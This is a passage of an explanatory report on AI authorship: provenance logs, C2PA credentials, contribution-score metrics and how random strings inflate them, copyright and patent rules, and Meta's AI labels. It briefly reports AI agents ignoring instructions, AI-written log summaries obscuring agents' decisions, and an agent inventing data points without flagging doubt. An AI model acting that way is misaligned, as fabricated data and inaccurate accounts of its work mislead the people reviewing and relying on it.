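Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) tried stricter rules at Idaho National Laboratory, as described in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. They used AI agents to add to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion energy systems. TMAP8 complies with a quality standard for nuclear software that requires developers to document their procedures and have someone else check their work.

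The team required each commit to state how much AI was involved and in what way. The Linux kernel project also asks this of its contributors. Each commit also had to link to an explanation of the change's purpose. The team stored the agents' session logs, machine-readable records of the exchanges between developer and agent, and linked them to the commits. A human other than the developer had to review the result, and a second AI agent could not do this instead.

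The team tested the rules on two tasks, each of which was to reproduce a published experiment in the simulation. The second took about 70 commits, some by people alone and others by people working with an agent.

The raw session logs were available throughout, but people need something shorter to read. AI-written summaries of the logs abbreviated or obscured the agent's decisions "in notable ways". This is an observation from two projects, not a measured error rate. It is still worrying because few reviewers will read a raw log when they have a fluent summary, so they may approve an account that doesn't match what the agent did.

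Bhave and colleagues suggest instructing agents to preserve critical decisions and prompts. But they found that agents neglected written instructions during long sessions, even though the instructions were still in the project's files. For records that must not go missing, they recommend a script that runs automatically before every commit and adds the session log. The script can ensure that the log is present, but it can't ensure that a summary of the log is accurate.

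A complete log would not have prevented the agents' most serious mistakes either. In the first task, the agent left a term out of an equation, as the original publication had, and the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. In the second, the agent read data points off a graph and made some up, without expressing any doubt. A session log can contain such mistakes with nothing to mark them. People who understood the physics had to find the missing term through review and testing.

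The team treats the person directing the agent as the author of the whole contribution, regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. This rule assigns responsibility for the code, and the Copyright Office would not accept it as a test of who wrote it.

### Missing and false entries

Content Credentials often disappear after a file leaves its creator. Social media platforms commonly resize or compress pictures, and the resulting copies can have a missing or corrupted manifest. Taking a screenshot or exporting the file through a program that discards metadata can also remove the manifest. If Lopez prints her book, the paper copies have no manifest.

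C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and let people find it again. A program can hide an identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark, or compute a fingerprint from the picture's appearance and search for a match. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but people can sometimes remove or fake it. Fingerprints give approximate matches, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

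C2PA also advises caution toward files without valid credentials. But a missing manifest is weak evidence of anything, because an honest photographer may have used an old camera or posted the picture on a platform that removed the manifest.

Logs also leave out work done outside the software that keeps them. In the original version of Lopez's story, she printed page 9 and repainted it by hand. A log of that process would go straight from the generated picture to a scan of the finished page, with no record of the repainting, the most human part of the work. She could film herself painting, but she would have to think of it beforehand.

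Shared accounts can also obscure who wrote a prompt. If Lopez and a designer at her publisher share a subscription to the image generator, the log will list both people's prompts under one account. An identity assertion may not help, since it proves control of a credential, not who typed the prompt. Separate accounts would mostly solve this if people do not share passwords.

A record can mislead even when every signature in it is valid. Suppose Lopez takes a screenshot of an AI-generated picture, which removes its manifest. She opens the screenshot in her painting program, adds a few brushstrokes and exports it. The program signs a manifest that accurately lists an opened file and some human edits but omits the image generator. A viewer who sees "humanEdits" and a trusted signature could easily conclude that Lopez painted the picture.

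Schnell points out that a valid signature does not prove that a recorded history is true or complete. *Who Wrote This?* was itself written partly with AI, and he describes the process in some detail. An OpenAI model proposed structures and titles, identified literature and generated portions of early drafts. Schnell chose the problem and the examples, checked the cited literature, corrected errors and rewrote most sections. This account is far more informative than a label of "human" or "AI", but readers still have to trust it, as an examiner has to trust a registration form. A signed log would make later changes to the account easier to detect, but it could still leave out a conversation with another chatbot.

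*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical white paper on C2PA, argues that people should not yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. For legal evidence, the advice is sound if it means that a court should not decide a case on a manifest alone. The court could still consider one alongside drafts, testimony and the original files. A manifest with an independent timestamp would have helped the user in Beijing show that the records were not re-created later.

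### Storage and privacy

Bhave and colleagues found that raw session logs accumulate quickly and can noticeably enlarge a project's files. They suggest keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older logs. Lossless compression is harmless, but simplification is risky for a copyright owner because a dispute may begin years after the work was finished. The simplified version might also omit the agent's decisions, as the AI-written summaries did.

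Detailed records take effort as well. Xexéo expects that authors who have to classify every paragraph in several ways will get tired and become inconsistent, and that the results will look more precise than they are. Automatic logging avoids most of this work, but it collects more than people may want to share. A keystroke log can contain sentences the writer deleted for good reason.

C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises developers to get the prompt author's consent before embedding them in a manifest. But if the hospital's writer pasted a patient's question into a chatbot while working on the leaflet, the writer's consent would not protect the patient.

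Where the prompt is stored therefore matters. Lopez can keep a private log and show it to a court if she has to, but a prompt embedded in a picture may reach everyone who downloads the file. Jason Allen refused to show his prompts to the Copyright Office examiner, so he probably would not have attached them to every copy of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*.

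## Whether a record can show how much of a work is human

A process log lists who did what to a file, but universities, publishers and employers often want just a figure for how much of the work is human. Several research groups have tried to produce such a figure, called a contribution score.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that a computer can calculate from a person's prompt and the text a language model wrote in response.

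### Surprisal and the score

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Using natural logarithms, a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 6.9. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

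Xie and colleagues calculate this total twice for the same text, y. I(y) is the total when the model has no prompt. I(y|x) is the total when the model also has the person's prompt, x. The prompt usually makes the text easier to predict, so the second total is smaller. The score, written with the Greek letter phi, is the proportion by which it is smaller:

φ = 1 − I(y|x) / I(y)

In an example from *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026), a text has 100 nats of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it. The prompt accounts for the other 60, so the score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6, which Xie and colleagues would read as a human contribution of 60 percent.

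If Maria Lopez pastes in her whole story about the lighthouse keeper's cat and asks the model to polish it, the score is high because nearly every word of the result is easy to predict from what she pasted. If she only asks for a story about a cat in a lighthouse, the score is lower because her prompt makes "cat" and "lamp" more likely but barely helps predict the other words.

### How Xie and colleagues tested it

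The researchers collected 2,000 existing texts in each of four domains: news articles, abstracts of research papers, patent abstracts and poems. From each text they made a series of requests that gave a model less and less of the original. The first request supplied the full text for polishing, the second supplied a summary, the third supplied only the title, and the last supplied a subject of a few words. Poems had no subject request because their titles were already so short. The average news article had 533 words, its summary 78 and its title nine.

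The average scores fell in the expected order in all four domains. The order also held when one model scored another model's text, which is useful because companies often do not release their models' probabilities. Asking for a formal, informal or storytelling style made little difference.

Xie and colleagues then compared the score with human judgment. Three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs and chose the one in each pair with the higher human contribution. The majority's choice matched the score in 95.93 percent of pairs.

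That figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the close calls. The annotators' instructions also defined human contribution as the information in the human input relative to the total information in the output. The formula is based on the same idea, so the annotators were largely checking whether its scores matched that definition. They might have chosen differently without it.

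The team also tried to inflate the score by adding "Always choose words you rarely use" or "Mimic human writing" to the prompts. Neither instruction had much effect, though the researchers warned that more sophisticated attacks might work.

### Copied strings

In the attack that worked, Amin and colleagues simply put a few random strings, such as "PX-7A9-A11", into the prompt and asked the model to include them in its article. Such a string is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but nearly certain with it, so the formula gives the person almost full credit for it, although it adds nothing to the news.

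They first repeated part of the original test on 30 news items with the model Llama-3.1-8B, then added eight strings to the title request:

| What the person supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full draft to polish | 0.85 |
| Title and eight random strings | about 0.74 |
| Summary of the key ideas | 0.71 |
| Title | 0.54 |
| Subject | 0.49 |

By this measure, a person who supplies a headline and some gibberish has contributed slightly more than one who supplies the article's main ideas.

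The main experiment used seven models and 300 news items, with each model scoring its own output. The researchers took each article a model had generated from a title and added a line containing eight random strings, then scored this fixed text several times, changing only the prompt they gave the scoring model. Including the same strings in the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 points out of 100, depending on the model. The score rose for all 2,100 combinations of model and article. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 17 to 68, so the same text went from being rated mostly machine-made to mostly human.

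Prompts with different strings in the same format produced part of the increase, because they let the scoring model predict the layout of the added line. The other 16 to 29 points depended on the exact strings. A smaller experiment with three models and 200 scientific abstracts gave similar results, with the matching strings raising the average score by 43 to 47 points.

Amin and colleagues also had the models work the strings into the articles themselves. The articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.85 when the scoring model had the full prompt and 0.15 when it had only the title request. Scores could differ this much without any cheating. An AI company may keep the whole prompt, including instructions and documents its software added, while a teacher has only what the student typed, so the two could correctly calculate very different scores for the same essay.

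The strings are arguably information that the person supplied, and Amin and colleagues accept this for some tasks. In a laboratory protocol, a sample number may be the most important thing on the page. But if someone must first decide which strings matter, the measure no longer relies on probabilities alone.

The original tests could not have exposed the problem because the amount of information and the amount of the article's substance always rose and fell together. A summary, for example, contains more of both than a title. The falling scores were therefore consistent with a measure of either one.

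### Why a few strings count for so much

The effect occurs because surprisal adds up across a text, so the score for the whole is an average of the scores for its parts, weighted by each part's share of the total surprisal.

In the paper's example, the body of an article has 400 nats and a score of 0.40. A line of random strings adds 100 nats and, because the prompt contains the strings, has a score of 0.95. The body makes up 0.8 of the surprisal and the strings 0.2, so the whole text scores

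0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

Counting nats gives the same answer. The prompt accounts for 160 nats of the body and 95 nats of the strings, or 255 out of 500.

The calculation does not take into account a passage's length or importance. Fluent prose by a language model has about one nat of surprisal per token, while a random string has several. Amin and colleagues estimate that their eight strings carried about half the surprisal of a roughly 200-word article, at least for Llama-3.1-8B.

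The averaging also explains when padding fails. Adding strings pulls a text's score toward that of the strings, so a polished human draft that already scores 0.85 gains nothing. For three of the seven models, adding the line to a finished article lowered the average score, even when the prompt contained the strings. When the models worked the strings in themselves, the average rose for all seven, by 13 to 27 points.

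This is a crude way to cheat, because any editor would notice "PX-7A9-A11" in a news story. Less conspicuous versions, such as requiring two rare words, added only about three points. But removing odd strings before scoring would not fix the measure, because names, quotations and real measurements are also hard to guess and easy to copy, and some of them are what a good reporter contributes.

### Scores without a prompt

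Often nobody has the prompt, and in these cases Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum a person must have contributed. They replace I(y|x) with a fixed allowance for each token, based on how predictable a model's output usually is when the prompt is known. They count any surprisal above the allowance as human.

The estimate therefore depends only on how surprising the text is on average. Adding eight random strings to Llama-3.1-8B's articles raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.68, with no prompt involved.

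People who write plainly could lose out for the same reason. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues on seven AI detectors, several of which relied on predictability. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6 percent, so the essays were more likely to pass as human once AI had changed them. The experiment tested older detectors rather than contribution scores, but a score based on average surprisal has the same weakness.

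*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) also criticizes the formula for comparing a person's prompt with no prompt at all, since even a user who makes minimal effort has to say what they want. In Amin and colleagues' results, for example, a request that named only a subject scored 0.49, as if a few words had supplied about half the article.

Their own method borrows an idea from baseball statistics, which compare a player with a replacement that any team could easily get. The replacement here is a document that a language model writes from the task description alone. The method has four steps:

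1. A model extracts the content of the document being judged, for example as a list of claims, and does the same for the replacement.
2. It writes a new version of each document from its list.
3. The researchers measure how surprising the new versions are to a model that knows only the task.
4. They remove content and repeat the comparison until the document is no more surprising than the replacement.

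The score is the fraction of the content that had to be removed. Because the method never scores the original wording, paraphrasing or translating a document barely changes its score. In tests on news articles, peer reviews and argumentative essays, the method separated documents based on human ideas from those a model had generated from a generic request.

This measures ideas better than Xie and colleagues' formula does, and it should be fairer to people who write plainly. Copied strings might still raise the score, since a model listing an article's claims could well include a made-up protocol code. The measure also cannot show whether the unusual content came from a person or a second AI system.

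### Two histories behind one prompt

The difficulty about sources affects every method that relies on the recorded prompt and the final text, which Amin and colleagues call the transcript. They prove that no such method can be reliable in every case. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a person works out an argument, types it into a prompt and has a model polish it. Call the person's true contribution c.
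2. Now suppose another AI system wrote that same prompt. The person pasted it in and received the same final text. The person's contribution is 0.
3. The transcript is identical in both cases, so the method has to return the same number for both. Call that number f.
4. If f is at least half of c, the method is wrong by at least half of c in the second case.
5. If f is less than half of c, the method is wrong by more than half of c in the first case.

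Whatever the method's estimate, the error is at least c/2 in one of the two cases. If c is 0.8, an estimate of 0.7 is off by 0.1 for the honest writer and by 0.7 for the other. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.4, which is off by 0.4 for both. Choosing the estimate at random does not help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least c.

The proof does not depend on how good the method is, so the same limit would apply to a far more capable model or to a human expert who read the same prompt and text. The limit is also highest where the transcript appears most favorable to the writer, because a detailed and original prompt raises the contribution at stake.

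The proof by Amin and colleagues concerns the worst case, so a score can still be accurate on average where people work in a stable and known way. A publisher whose staff nearly all write their own prompts might reasonably use such a score to compare this year's manuscripts with last year's. It should not use the score to decide whether a particular employee did the work, and the researchers themselves say that such scores should not settle questions about individuals.

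### Evidence that separates the histories

A record can avoid this limit only if it differs between the two histories. Amin and colleagues suggest authenticated logs of the person's exchanges with AI systems, revision histories, and Content Credentials, which are signed records for media files.

Such evidence helps only if it covers the step in doubt. A log of the final session might show that the prompt was pasted in, but the person could have copied it from their own notes. A log from the other AI system would show where the prompt came from, but someone would have to know to ask for it. A keystroke log would not help if the person had retyped the prompt from another screen. Supervised writing is stronger evidence because it prevents the person from copying the prompt from another AI system. Schnell also suggests asking writers to explain and defend their arguments, though this shows what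 they understand now rather than how they produced the text.

Partial evidence can still make an estimate more accurate. Suppose the transcript alone is compatible with any contribution from 0 to 0.8. No method can then guarantee an error below 0.4, half that range. If dated drafts show that the contribution was at least 0.6, the range shrinks to 0.2 and the guaranteed error to 0.1. Most of the improvement comes from the drafts, whichever formula someone then uses to estimate the contribution.

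Even a complete record would not produce a single correct percentage, because the human share of a work can be measured in more than one way. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset on how students write essays with ChatGPT, includes two measures based on the students' edits. One is the percentage of the final essay's words that the student wrote. The other is the student's share of all additions and deletions, including deletions of ChatGPT's text.

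If a student pastes in 500 words from ChatGPT, deletes 200 of them and writes 100 new ones, the final essay has 400 words, of which the student wrote 25 percent. But if every word added or deleted counts as a change, the student made 300 of the 800 changes, or about 38 percent. The choice between these measures depends on whether deleting text counts as contributing. In the dataset, final essays tended to be almost entirely the student's words or almost entirely ChatGPT's, yet by the second measure, many students appeared to have edited substantially. Neither measure fully captures planning or the effort of deciding whether to keep a passage.

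### The Copyright Office's question

A contribution score would not help much with a copyright application, even if everyone trusted it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) tells applicants who have put AI-generated text into a larger work to claim the portions that a human wrote. The Office does not require them to state what proportion of the work is human.

A single score for human involvement doesn't show who wrote which parts of a book. Suppose two ten-chapter books both score 0.6. In the first, the author wrote six chapters and a model wrote four. In the second, the author outlined every chapter and the model wrote all the sentences. The first author has a copyright in the text of six chapters, while the second may have none in the wording of any chapter. If somebody copies chapter nine of the first book, the court has to know who wrote that chapter.

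The Office's guidance considers "the extent to which the human had creative control over the work's expression". This sounds like a request for a quantity, but a person can supply a great deal of information without having that control. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* quotes the Office's 2025 report as saying that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". The Office was discussing artists who leave something to chance, such as Jackson Pollock, but the remark also fits software that scores text well, because the formula by Xie and colleagues measures predictability.

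A work can therefore score high without qualifying for copyright. A long prompt full of facts and plot points makes the output more predictable and raises the score, but the Office treats it as a set of instructions. Sharma and colleagues describe a peer reviewer who finds the flaw in a proof and has an AI system write the review. They want her discovery to count toward the score, which is sensible for judging peer review. She would not hold copyright in the system's sentences, because her discovery is an idea, which copyright does not protect. Making a score better at detecting original ideas makes it less suitable for copyright.

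Conversely, an editor who generates a hundred poems from one-line prompts and arranges thirty of them creatively may own the arrangement, although every poem would have a low score. Xie and colleagues advise caution in using their measure for copyright because editing, selecting and compiling AI output can be significant creative work. They also say that informational contribution is not the same as authorship.

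A score matches the legal result more closely when the output contains a person's own sentences from the prompt, because the prompt makes those sentences almost perfectly predictable and copyright usually covers them. Anyone with the prompt and the output can find these sentences by comparing the two, without calculating a probability. The same comparison would show that "PX-7A9-A11" is a copied string with no creativity in it.

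The Copyright Office looks for specific human elements, as it did in *Rose Enigma*, an image Kristina Kashtanova made from a hand-drawn illustration. According to the Copyright Alliance, the elements the Office found included the mask's outline, Kashtanova's arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the four leaves. Recording the image as 40 or 70 percent human would not have identified any of them.

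A percentage would not settle whether an applicant has to disclaim AI-generated material. Robert Kasunic of the U.S. Copyright Office said in 2023 that whether such material is more than de minimis is a qualitative question as well as a quantitative one. A dozen generated lines of verse can therefore need a disclaimer.

For copyright, the most useful part of this research may be the credit given to each passage, which Amin and colleagues recommend publishing along with the total score. A lawyer who has the prompts could use that list to find the passages that the prompts explain least, then ask the author to say who wrote them.

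## Where legal authorship, technical origin and responsibility differ

The example of the hospital's medicine leaflet involved three questions: who created the expression, how the file was produced, and who is responsible for its use. The table below applies them to five other cases, in which the answers often diverge. The second column follows US copyright law. The last column is simplified, because liability also depends on the kind of harm.

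| Case | Who created the expression | How it came about | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image chosen after hundreds of prompts | The AI system, apart from the person's own edits | A person wrote prompts and chose among outputs; the system generated every image | Whoever publishes it |
| Human essay polished by AI | The writer, except for new wording from the AI system | The writer drafted, the system revised, the writer accepted the revisions | The writer |
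| Photograph with a small AI edit | The photographer | A person took the picture; an AI tool filled in a small area | The photographer and any outlet that publishes it |
| Company report drafted by AI and approved by a manager | The AI system, apart from passages that staff wrote | An employee asked for a draft, the system wrote it, the manager approved it | The company and, within it, the manager |
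| Mathematics paper with ideas from a model and text rewritten by people | The people who rewrote it | The model produced the main ideas; people checked and rewrote the proof | The named authors |

AI systems create expression in several of these cases but answer for none of them. A model cannot pay damages or lose its job.

### The image and the essay

A process log of Jason Allen's 624 prompts would show extensive human activity, but the Copyright Office considered who decided the picture's details and attributed most of those decisions to Midjourney.

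Lacking copyright in an AI output does not reduce a person's responsibility for it. If someone generates a realistic picture of a politician taking a bribe and posts it as news, the politician can sue that person, who may hold no copyright in the picture.

The opposite mismatch can arise when a student writes a 2,000-word essay and asks a model to correct the grammar. If the model changes a comma or a verb ending in nearly every sentence, a log would show AI edits throughout, but the student would keep the copyright in the whole essay, except for any sentences the model replaced with its own. Xexéo reports that Springer Nature similarly distinguishes AI-assisted copy editing from generative editorial work and holds people accountable for the final text in both cases.

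Accountability for the whole text matters because a tiny edit can cause serious harm. If the student wrote that a drug "may lower blood pressure" and the model deleted "may", the student would have made a false medical claim, even though the change would not matter under copyright law and would appear in a log as one of hundreds.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began labeling pictures on Instagram and its other platforms "Made with AI". Its systems looked for signals that editing software leaves in a file. According to Meta, a photo may carry such a signal even if the software used AI only to change its size or color.

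The photography site PetaPixel tested Instagram's "Made with AI" label on a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul. Instagram applied the label after the tester removed a tiny mark from a wall with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Photoshop. Removing the mark with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or the Clone Stamp gave the same visible result but no label, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). The site got the label again after removing a speck of dust from a beach scene, as described in *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024).

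The label was correct only in the sense that the photographer had used an AI tool. Most viewers would have taken "Made with AI" to mean the scene was artificial. Two photographs that looked identical could have different labels because of a software choice that viewers couldn't see.

Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a summary of Meta's own case study, reports that the flags on minor edits surprised many creators. In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". It kept applying the label to the same kinds of images, as PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) noted. In September Meta moved the label into a menu for images that people had only edited with AI and left it in plain view on fully generated ones.

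The complaints continued. In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that the label was appearing on photographs after users removed the backgrounds with the design program Canva, and that some AI-generated images had no label.

On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that creators must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio themselves. The rule exempts minimally edited images and obviously unreal content, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). If Meta detects an unlabeled post that needs a label, it limits the post's reach until the creator discloses the AI use or wins an appeal. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) says the change gives creators more of the responsibility. *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated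 images and videos* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that Instagram also has a "Captured with a camera" label, which permits minor edits.

Meta's rule now resembles copyright registration in that the creator makes the statement and can leave out minor edits. But Meta's test is whether a picture could fool people, while the Copyright Office's is whether the generated material is creative enough for copyright. A generated cartoon needs no label on Instagram, but an applicant who registers it has to disclaim it. If a news photographer used AI to remove a pistol from a demonstrator's hand, the generated patch could well be de minimis for copyright, but the edit would still deceive viewers, and the photographer and the newspaper would be responsible for it.

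### The approved company report

A manager who approves an AI-drafted company report does not become its author. The company can claim copyright in the passages its employees wrote, as works made for hire, but a competitor could copy the rest. If an AI-drafted page overstates the company's sales and investors rely on it, the company is still responsible for the figure.

The reprimand of Brian Mitchell, a patent attorney in California, illustrates how this works for an individual. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published it in August 2026. Mitchell had submitted a chart of proposed interpretations of a patent's claims, the sentences that define what the patent covers. According to Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*, generative AI had invented some of the chart's citations to the patent's record. Mitchell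 had drafted the interpretations with one AI tool and had a second tool review them, but the false citations still reached the court, according to Kline (2026) in *In re Mitchell*.

Under copyright law, much of that chart might have no human author. The USPTO disciplined Mitchell for submitting it and did not need to know who had written each sentence.

A process log of the company report could identify the manager, the version and the time of approval, but it would be weaker evidence that the manager had read the report. The software might record that a sixty-page document was open for forty seconds, which would suggest that the manager had not read it all. A record that it was open all afternoon would prove little, because the manager could have left it open without reading it.

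Some organizations use the word "author" for the person with this kind of responsibility. The Idaho National Laboratory team, for example, used it for whoever directed an AI agent. This use of the word at least makes it clear who must fix a bug.

### A mathematics paper with ideas from AI

On November 23, 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. For example, it could show how to join a group of towns with the least cable. Their algorithm finds one in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms either came extremely close to that speed or reached it by making random choices.

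Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas in their paper "were entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They said they carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the problem it addresses a huge one that had been open for decades. His wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

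If the three researchers wrote the text in their own words, they hold the copyright in it. Copyright does not cover an algorithm or the reasoning in a proof, so the AI's ideas do not weaken their claim. They would have to disclaim any substantial passages they kept from the model's draft. If they rewrote everything, they could register the paper without mentioning AI, and the application would be accurate.

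Allen had the idea for a picture, and Midjourney supplied the expression. In the mathematics paper, the model supplied the ideas, but copyright law credits the people because they supplied the expression.

Rewriting a model's proof can take skill. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, comparing the writing to that of someone "on psychedelics", with much that was unclear and many unexplained references to earlier work. Software had checked the proof, but that did not make it readable. A person who turns such a text into a clear explanation chooses the words, and often the order and examples too.

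Mathematicians, however, give most of the credit for a result like this to whoever had the idea. A register that listed only the three researchers would be correct about the text but would omit who had the idea. Khanna, Putterman and Song included that information in the paper, although copyright law did not require it.

Academic publishing has its own definition of an author. According to Xexéo, the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society that publishes computer science research, requires an author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and is accountable for the work. Khanna, Putterman and Song can be accountable because they checked the proof and can correct it. It is less clear whether checking and rewriting contribute enough when the main ideas came from elsewhere, but they should probably count. Otherwise a correct and important paper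 might have no eligible author, and readers would have nobody to contact about mistakes.

### Patents and the source of an idea

Patent law is concerned with ideas, which copyright does not protect. An inventor is the person who conceived the invention, according to the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). Conception requires a "specific, settled idea" of how to solve the problem, so someone who has only an aim or a plan for research has not yet conceived anything. The idea must be so clear in the inventor's mind that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

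In 2022 the federal appeals court for patents held that only a human being can be an inventor, in *Thaler v. Vidal*, another case that Stephen Thaler lost. In February 2024 the USPTO told examiners to assess people who invent with AI using a test for joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025, reasoning that an AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no joint inventor. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and research databases, even though they may generate ideas.

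If an engineer designs a hinge that cannot pinch a child's fingers and has a model write the entire description, she is still the inventor of the hinge, even though nobody owns the copyright in the description.

Now suppose she only asks the model for a hinge that will not pinch, and it returns a complete design. She checks the design, improves the explanation and draws her own diagrams. She owns the copyright in her diagrams and what she wrote. But she had only a goal before the model answered, so on a strict reading no human conceived the hinge and nobody can patent it.

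The USPTO's guidance does not analyze this case, and the comparison with laboratory equipment does not help much, because laboratory equipment does not propose designs. The engineer could argue that she formed a settled idea when she read and understood the hinge design. She could also cite the guidance's statement that inventors may use other people's ideas and help. But a person who learns of a finished invention from a colleague does not become its inventor, and it would be odd if learning of it from a model made her one.

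Khanna, Putterman and Song do not face this problem with their algorithm, because a mathematical algorithm alone cannot be patented. But a patent applicant who described an engine's origin in the same words would give anyone challenging the patent strong evidence.

The USPTO generally presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors, and its guidance has no counterpart to the copyright disclaimer. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises inventors and companies to document the human contribution. Inventors need different evidence from copyright owners. A dated sketch from before the first prompt could help prove that an engineer conceived a hinge herself, while someone claiming copyright in an edited picture needs a record of their changes to the AI's output.

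### How people judge their own contribution

Registration depends on applicants describing their own part in a work. *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) studied how people do this and compared their judgments with a detailed record.

Twenty people at a large software company, half of them novices at image editing, edited pictures with a program called Roop. Each completed two tasks of about 15 minutes. In one, they chose the areas to change and described what they wanted. In the other, AI also suggested changes, which they could accept, reject or redirect. An image model carried out the edits in both tasks. Roop stored each suggestion and response with the part of the picture it concerned. The researchers call this spatial provenance.

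After the task with suggestions, participants circled areas in red if the creative decisions were mainly theirs, blue if they were mainly the AI's, and purple if they were shared. They did this before seeing Roop's heat map, which showed how much recorded back-and-forth each area had involved.

Fourteen of the 20 participants rated their creative role lower when AI made suggestions, four rated it higher, and two rated it the same. The median rating fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. The pictures and the participants' goals also differed between tasks, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop.

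Eleven participants distinguished asking for something from deciding how it looked. One explained, "I wanted zombies. I didn't know what specific kind of zombies." The Copyright Office makes the same distinction about prompts. Roop gave the maximum score to any change that a participant had started by marking an area and describing the edit, so edits like this one were at the top of the heat map's scale. The participant who asked for zombies thought the map overstated their contribution.

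For other areas, Roop combined counts of chat messages, previews and requests for similar options with whether the person had rejected or applied a suggestion, then ranked the areas within each session. The researchers intended this to start a discussion, not to measure authorship, and some of the disagreements came from the scoring rule. But participants also disagreed about what effort meant, even in exchanges whose records could look much the same. One who kept redirecting unsuitable suggestions felt that they had done "the heavy lifting". Another argued with the AI at length over a road, gave up, and credited the AI with the result.

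Looking at the record also led six participants to reconsider what they had done or where an idea had come from. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's work, but after seeing the opinions they had given about how the buildings should look, said the marking should show more human involvement. Another had completely forgotten making an addition to a car. These sessions lasted only 60 to 75 minutes. The research Xiao cites found people misremembering the source of ideas and text after a week, and a copyright applicant may register a book many months after writing it.

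Remembering more did not always change whom participants credited. The participant with the road also found a request they had forgotten, but still credited the AI. The study cannot isolate the effect of the heat map, because the interviewers were asking participants to reflect at the same time and had described its colors in terms of human and AI effort.

Sahni and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Fiona Draxler and others, in which people sometimes declared authorship of AI-generated text that did not feel like theirs. A signed declaration of authorship may therefore not reflect even the signer's own view of their part.

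### Which disagreements better logs could settle

A more detailed record would have prevented much of the trouble with Meta's label. Content Credentials can already store the coordinates of an edited area, so a platform that received and used them could distinguish the removal of a speck of dust from the addition of a generated beach. Saved versions of the polished essay would show which sentences the model had rewritten. Separate accounts for the company report would identify the employee who asked for the draft and the manager who approved it.

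Allen's case is mostly a disagreement about how to define creation. The prompts he withheld might have earned him credit for particular details, but even with a complete log, choosing an image would not count as creating it unless the law changed.

The researchers disclosed that the main ideas in the mathematics paper came from AI, but they can still own the text and answer for the proof. Legal authorship, technical origin and responsibility would therefore differ even with a better log. If a form had only an "author" field, the researchers could fill it in truthfully without revealing where the ideas came from. Recording that would require a separate field.

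## Rules that already require a record of human involvement

The European Union's AI Act will require some AI systems to log who checked their results, which copyright registration does not require. The Act became law in 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages, and amendments published in July 2026 postponed many of them, including the logging requirement. A rule about AI-written text is already in force.

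The Act separates providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them professionally. If the hospital with the medicine leaflet were in the EU, it would be the deployer, and the company that developed the AI system would be the provider.

### Reviewed text in the EU

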